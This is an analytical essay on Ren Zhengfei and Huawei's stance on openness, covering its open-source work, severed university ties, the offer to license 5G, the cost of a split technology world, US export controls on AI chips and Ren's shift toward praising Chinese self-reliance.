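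Huawei has publicly explained why it supports open source. In September 2026 its chief open-source liaison officer, Ren Xudong, listed four benefits: open source challenges closed monopolies, sets standards, wins users and shares costs (今日热点网, *任旭东：开源共创，携手迈向Agent-Native新时代*, 2026). The same month Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new graduates that in computing Huawei aims to become Nvidia. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) summarises his plan as making any model in the world run well on Ascend. A company with that plan has good reason to give software away, because it makes its money on the chips.

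A model that runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips links the two systems, which keeps the world more connected than HarmonyOS does. Huawei also works within international projects. It was a founding member of the foundation behind Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running software in data centres, and it started OpenAN, a project for automating telephone networks, with China Mobile and the French carrier Orange.

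American legislators are suspicious of this participation. In a letter to Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the company had sponsored a Linux Foundation report urging developers to help break the "Duopoly Dominance" of Apple and Google. It also objected that Futurewei had helped launch a project at the foundation in an apparent attempt to legitimise HarmonyOS Next. The facts are compatible with both readings, since Huawei was openly pursuing its own interests, as the American members of such foundations also do.

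### General AI and industrial AI

Ren's view of AI helps explain why he thinks models are worth sharing. In November 2025 he said that the United States is pursuing artificial general intelligence, which would match people in every area, and superintelligence, which would surpass them, in order to answer questions such as what it means to be human. He said China is putting AI to practical use, and cited unmanned mines and ports, a model that makes blast furnaces 1% more efficient, and another that sorts coal 0.1% more precisely, a gain that adds up over billions of tonnes. He expects technology companies to contribute 2% of the value that AI creates and the industries using it the other 98%. If he is right, a company that gives away a model gives up little compared with what its users can gain.

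The South China Morning Post called the contrast a "subtle dig" that reflects Huawei's own investment strategy. The contrast oversimplifies both countries. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, says its goal is general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence two months before Ren spoke. American companies also sell a lot of AI to factories and hospitals.

Ren was more careful about the future, saying that Huawei looks three to five years ahead and that he does not know where AI is going beyond that. He had been bolder in October 2024, saying that AI would not be able to recreate itself within 30 years. He also predicted a surplus of computing power "in the near future". That surplus had not reached China by July 2026, when Zheng described shortages of advanced hardware at Chinese companies.

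### Who gains from openness

Someone who is behind has more to learn from an open exchange than someone who is ahead, and Ren says Huawei is behind on chips. An American official could fairly conclude that he is asking the leader to give up its lead. One of Ren's own stories, in which open theory helped Huawei get around engineering that was closed to it, supports that conclusion. He told a professor from Belarus that the country's theory of heat had helped Huawei develop cutting-edge technologies "outside of the US's control".

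Ren replies that the leader gains too. He argues that the United States became strong by attracting talented people from everywhere, and that it can't make money from technology it refuses to sell. The weather model supports his view, since Europe led in forecasting and still benefited from what Huawei did with its data. But his first point is a reason to admit foreign scientists and his second is a reason to sell products; neither is a reason for Washington to share the knowledge behind its most advanced chips. Ren also understates the American restrictions when he says they fall almost entirely on Huawei, which has not been true since the controls of October 2022.

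Huawei's secrecy about its chips is harder to defend than Ren's distinction suggests. Lim (2024), in *Huawei is 'still struggling,' says founder Ren Zhengfei*, noted that it was still unclear how the company obtained the advanced tools and processors for its new products. Nvidia and TSMC also guard their methods, and anything Huawei disclosed would help Washington close gaps in its export controls. Ren's rule permits this secrecy, but it lets each company decide what counts as engineering, so it never obliges Huawei to publish anything it would rather keep secret.

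### Severed research ties

According to Huawei's *Academic Salon 2018 Report* (2018), the company brought together more than 100 people from universities, industry and government in London in June 2018 to discuss working with academia. But Oxford stopped accepting new research money from Huawei in January 2019. Berkeley, Stanford and MIT made similar decisions within months, and MIT cited the federal investigations into sanctions violations.

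That September, Ren suggested easing the conflict by funding more American professors without taking their results, according to Huawei's transcript of his interview with Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times*. On those terms a university would lose nothing, and since the professors would publish their work, China would learn no more than everyone else. But universities also worried about federal funding and their reputations. A sponsor can also benefit without owning results, by getting to know the best researchers early. Ren says Huawei works with the ICPC without "any particular purpose". Qin (2024), in *Ren Zhengfei*, reports that the company has hired some of the contestants.

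Huawei then tried something close to Ren's idea, but in secret. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company was the sole funder of a research competition run by the foundation of Optica, an optics society in Washington. The competition had awarded millions of dollars, including to scientists at American universities that barred their researchers from working with Huawei. Huawei said it had stayed anonymous to avoid seeming promotional. Optica decided to return the money. The scientists may well have been free to publish, but they couldn't choose whether to accept Huawei's money because they didn't know where it came from. The secrecy also confirmed the suspicion Ren had meant his offer to remove.

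Other ties have survived or grown. Huawei says its Hong Kong research centre grew from 100 people in 2019 to over 700 in 2025, drawn from more than 35 countries and regions. In November 2025 Ren spoke warmly of the company's long-standing research centre in Moscow. In May 2026 Hong Kong Polytechnic University hosted a seminar with Huawei on open-source AI infrastructure, according to PolyU's *Huawei experts shares vision and implementation for building open-source AI infrastructure* (2026). But Hong Kong is Chinese territory, and its universities face much less pressure to distance themselves from Huawei than those in Oxford or California.

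## The cost of a divided technology world, and Ren's change of tone

Ren argues against splitting the technology world mostly on the grounds of cost. He made this argument most fully in his September 2019 interview with Thomas Friedman, which Huawei (2019) transcribed.

Ren started from the fact that a company pays to develop a component once, however many it sells, so a larger market makes each one cheaper. In an invented example, a chip costs $10 billion to develop and 100 million people each buy a device that contains it, so development adds $100 to the cost of each device. If the market splits into two equal halves and each develops its own chip, each half has to recover $10 billion from 50 million people, or $200 per device. The development cost per device doubles, but if each device also costs $300 to make, the total rises only from $400 to $500.

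Ren's own numbers were more dramatic. He accepted that even a united world needs two suppliers of each component, in case a fire or an earthquake hits one. But if politics divides the world and each half wants two suppliers of its own, he argued, each of the four serves a quarter of the market at most, and the world pays for the same research four times.

Some of that duplication is useful, however, because rival companies try different designs and undercut each other, while a sole supplier can keep the savings for itself. Ren cited Microsoft's Windows and Office as an example of what scale can do, and thought no other vendor was likely to match them. Competition regulators have taken a less favorable view of the same products.

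Ren's argument about components also applies to whole networks, which depend on shared standards. In March 2020 the *South China Morning Post* asked him whether the world would end up with two versions of 5G. According to Huawei's transcript, he expected only one, because a company that builds to one standard can't enter markets that use another, and a country that set its own standard would be restricting itself. With 3G, rival standards meant that many phones stopped working abroad. The US government partly agreed with him. In June 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies share technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a licence, because uncertainty about the rules had kept some American engineers out of the discussions. 5G has remained a single standard, and the split has come in chips and phone software instead.

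Ren also argued that a supplier barred from a market loses revenue and ends up with a new competitor. He told Friedman that American technology is like snow on the Himalayas, which has value only when it melts and waters the fields below. He said that if Washington kept up its approach, dominant American companies would probably lose half of their global market share, and their former customers would find alternatives.

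Nvidia is the best test of this prediction so far, and its experience supports only half of it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, so the predicted rival has certainly appeared. But Nvidia's total sales have risen sharply, because customers elsewhere want more chips than it can make. A supplier in that position loses little when one market closes, at least until demand falls.

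Beijing is also partly responsible for the closure. Washington licensed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not yet shipped any. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

### The offer to license 5G

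Friedman's main argument to Ren was that the United States and China didn't trust each other enough for China to sell Americans technology like 5G. For thirty years, he said, Americans had bought "shallow things" from China, such as shirts and shoes. A 5G network is a "deep" thing that reaches into people's homes and private lives. The United States had been able to sell deep things to China because the Chinese had nowhere else to buy them, but now China had its own to sell. If the two countries didn't solve the Huawei problem, he said, globalisation would fracture.

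Ren replied that Huawei had no plans to sell its equipment in the United States. Instead, he offered to license its 5G technology to an American company, such as Amazon or Apple, which could then build and sell its own networks. When Friedman asked whether he had ever made the proposal in public, Ren said Friedman was probably the first to hear it.

He gave more detail to *The Economist* the next day. The buyer would get Huawei's technology and production techniques, but none of its employees, and could change the software so that neither Huawei nor anyone else had access. Huawei would still compete with the new company in other countries. Ren had not calculated a price or spoken to any potential buyer, and said the deal would make sense only for a company that expected to win a large share of the market.

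Ren thought that with Huawei's technology, the Americans could have their own 5G industry and go on to develop 6G from it. He thought this would restore a balance between China, Europe and the United States. China had Huawei and ZTE, and Europe had Ericsson and Nokia, but no large American company made 5G radio equipment.

This was a serious answer to Friedman, because an American company with its own copy of the code would not have to trust Huawei to behave well in future. It would still have to trust the existing code or check millions of lines for hidden weaknesses, and British inspectors had just complained about the code's quality. The offer also fits Ren's argument about cost, because although an additional supplier would duplicate later research, it would start from work Huawei had already paid for and build to the same standard.

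In October 2019 a Huawei executive, Vincent Pang, told Reuters that some American companies were in early talks, but no licence followed. A buyer would have depended on technology from a company under indictment, and a presidential order of May 2019 allowed the Commerce Department to block such deals. In February 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, suggested that the United States and its allies take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson instead, but they did not.

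Friedman had also asked whether the world was facing a "digital Berlin Wall", and Ren answered, "Possibly." He was more hopeful in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he appeared with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned of an arms race in AI. Ren said he did not think the world would split. He argued that there is only one scientific truth and that it spreads everywhere once somebody discovers it. Inventions can differ, he said, as makes of car do, and that competition is healthy. He expected more American pressure that year but thought Huawei could withstand it. Even if scientific knowledge spreads as he described, chip manufacturing could still split.

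### When a government accepts the loss

The main objection to Ren's argument is that he adds up everyone's losses, which governments don't have to do. Washington may accept a loss to American companies if China loses more, or if the United States ends up safer. Ren concedes part of this when he says that buyers should pay for a second supplier in case of an earthquake. An American official who worries about Beijing can reason the same way.

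China seems to be losing more on AI chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. A few South Korean and American companies make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

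The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that the controls should stay. It calculates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gets almost the same figure for 2027, but both rely on the companies' published roadmaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The controls explain a good deal of the gap, though probably not all of it, since Nvidia had a long head start in AI. In September 2019 Ren told Friedman that Huawei was about to announce the world's fastest AI platform, built from 1,024 Ascend chips, and that Google and Nvidia could do similar things but Huawei was "currently doing this better". He was boasting, but TSMC was then making the Ascend with a process close to the best in the world, until the controls forced it to stop a year later.

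Huawei's revenue record is more mixed. According to its annual reports, revenue peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020. In 2021 it fell by 29% to 637 billion, as Huawei ran short of chips for phones and no longer had Honor's sales. It recovered to 862 billion by 2024 and roughly 880 billion in 2025, still slightly below its level five years earlier.

Huawei also came to rely much more on China, which brought in 71% of its revenue in 2024, up from 52% in 2018. Revenue from the rest of the world was still almost 30% lower than in 2018. Washington partly succeeded if it wanted to push Huawei out of other countries' markets, but failed if it wanted to destroy the company. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council, recalls that officials thought the restrictions might be fatal, according to NetEase's Chinese translation of the *New York Times* article on Ren. She says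 they slowed Huawei down, but it has since regrouped.

In an estimate published in September 2026, World Trade Organization (WTO) economists found that if the world broke into rival geopolitical blocs, global output would be 5.1% lower by 2050 than otherwise and exports 18.6% lower, as BNN Bloomberg's *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform* (2026) reports. The poorest countries could lose most. In a harsher scenario, where a patchwork of free trade agreements replaces worldwide rules, output falls by 6.9%.

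This supports Ren's claim that a split is expensive, but the model covers trade in general, so it doesn't show how much of the loss would come from technology. A global total also doesn't answer the objection, because Washington could accept a 5% loss for the world if it expected China to bear more of it. *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* (冯, 2026) reports that Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, stressed that these are scenarios and not forecasts.

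Staiger did point out that when one side acts to make itself less vulnerable, the other may feel more vulnerable and respond, and both can get caught in a cycle of restrictions and retaliation. Washington may therefore get less security from its controls than it expects. China's efforts to do without American chips at least partly fit this pattern.

### From defiance to thanks

In 2019 Ren sounded defiant and mostly confident. "There's no way the US can crush us," he told the BBC in February, adding that if the lights went out in the West, the East would still shine. In September he said Huawei was like an aircraft riddled with bullet holes and had to patch them to get home. But he also told Friedman that the United States might be the loser, and assured *The Economist* that Huawei's growth would slow but the company would not lose money. Huawei has reported a profit every year since.

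He was already more cautious in the *South China Morning Post* interview of March 2020. He said Huawei would survive, but the question was whether it could keep its global leadership. To do that, it had to spend the next three to five years developing whatever it could no longer count on getting from the United States. He admitted Chinese factories could not yet fully make high-end chips. Yet he rejected removing everything American from Huawei's supply chain, and pointed out that even a two-day shutdown in the Philippines had made the company nervous about parts.

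The interviewer also asked what he thought of people who treat Huawei as a symbol of China. Ren answered that Huawei was a global company with 40,000 non-Chinese employees and owed its success to its global operations.

By August 2022 Ren had stopped sounding confident. In the memo that told staff to put survival first, he predicted a painful decade for the world economy and ordered the company to pursue profit and cash instead of size. It would shrink or close marginal businesses and give up some markets. He wrote that Huawei's ideal had once been to serve all humanity through globalisation, and was now to stay alive and earn a little wherever there was money. He presented this change as a financial necessity and did not call globalisation a mistake. The memo was meant to frighten managers into cutting costs, so it probably overstates his gloom, but he had reason to worry, because Huawei's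 revenue had just fallen by more than a quarter.

In February 2025 Ren was in the front row when Xi Jinping, China's president, met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing. According to the *People's Daily*, Ren told Xi that his worries about China's lack of "core and soul", meaning chips and operating systems, had eased. The *Financial Times* reported that he also described a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China at least 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. In 2020 he had talked about filling the gaps in Huawei's own supplies, but now he was describing a national programme to the head of state. He was unlikely to dwell on its difficulties in that setting.

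In an October 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, Ren asked the reporters to thank Donald Trump, whose first administration had imposed the restrictions. Stan quotes him as saying, "Pass on our thanks to him." Ren also asked them to tell the story of the "Trump Corridor", a gilded hallway at Huawei's headquarters that executives have named after the president. He said Huawei had become "a company of our own country" since the crackdown. He acknowledged that an advanced chip supply chain is hard to build, but predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips.

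He gave no date, so the prediction is hard to test, and Epoch AI's estimates make it unlikely to come true this decade. Ren gave the interview during the trial, and the newspaper published it two days after the jury convicted Huawei. His thanks were therefore not a reply to the verdict or to the November rule on rented chips.

### Whether the thanks contradict the argument

If a split harms everyone, Huawei has no reason to thank Trump, who did so much to bring it about. The thanks may be a joke. This is plausible because the corridor's golden ceiling and murals of Russian nobles on horseback suit its name, which the *New York Times* called a gesture of defiance. Huawei had also used Trump's name before. In the March 2020 interview, Ren explained that the company scraps its internal rules after five years, an idea it took from Trump's policy of repealing two regulations for each new one.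 Staff at first called Huawei's version the "Trump Sunset Provisions". Ren seemed to find the name funny, but he also thought the policy had made the company nimbler.

Ren's thanks look like the same mixture. Eric Xu had said much the same some months earlier, without joking. ChinaTechNews's *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) summarises him as saying that the American restrictions had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry. Since two of Huawei's leaders made the same point in one year, it is probably the company's view.

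Another possibility is that Ren changed his mind about globalisation. The best evidence is the phrase about "our own country", which contrasts sharply with the global company of 2020. But in November 2025 he was still telling ICPC contestants that China should open up further. In 2020 he said it was wrong to think China must overtake the West in basic theory, because theory ends up benefiting everyone. Predicting that China will overtake the United States in chips doesn't contradict that, since he has always treated chips as something companies compete over. His view of Huawei's place in the world has clearly changed, though, and the revenue figures show that its place did change.

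The most convincing explanation is that some people gain from a split even though the world as a whole loses. Ren's own argument implies this, since he warned in 2019 that barring a supplier from selling would create a rival, and in AI chips that rival is Huawei. Huawei now has firm government support and a large home market that Nvidia can barely enter. Ren can consistently thank Trump for this and say that the world pays more for chips as a result, but he can't also say that a split harms everyone.

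It is less clear that Huawei gained overall. It lost its best chip manufacturer, much of its phone business abroad and years of growth, and it still can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. There is a stronger case that its Chinese suppliers of parts and tools gained. Ren may simply be grateful for what Huawei learned, even if he would never have chosen the hardship.

### Ren and the official line

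China's government also often talks about openness. On 3 November 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, told an internet conference in Wuzhen that China opposes a "digital iron curtain" and will pursue innovation through openness and knowledge sharing (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). A month later Shi Yaobin, a senior member of China's legislature, accused "some economies" of stretching the idea of national security, putting up "high walls" and replacing common rules with "bloc-based standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China Focus*).

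Ren could have said most of this. But he has also criticised China when arguing for openness, whereas officials mainly criticise other governments. He told *The Economist* in 2019 that China was a bit behind schedule in opening its markets as it had promised when it joined the WTO. In the 2020 interview he praised the American separation of powers and said that narrow-minded nationalism would only hold Huawei back. In speeches on openness, officials rarely admit to delays by China, and they don't praise the American separation of powers.

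He also explained more carefully how a split causes harm, whereas the official case tends to cite a large number without explaining it. Xinhua's December article says that continued fragmentation could reduce world output by up to around 10% by 2050, but the WTO's figure for a world of rival blocs is 5.1%. The 10% is the gap between the WTO's worst scenario and one in which countries cooperate much more than they do today, as Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10 pct lower* (2026) correctly explained in September.

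Beijing calls for openness while pursuing self-reliance, and by 2026 Ren was doing the same. In 2019 he presented Huawei's own chips as a backup for a system he wanted to keep, but in his remarks to Xi and to the *New York Times* he treated a Chinese chip industry as an achievement in itself, as the government does. He may have moved towards the official line out of conviction or prudence, but he also had fewer foreign customers left to reassure.
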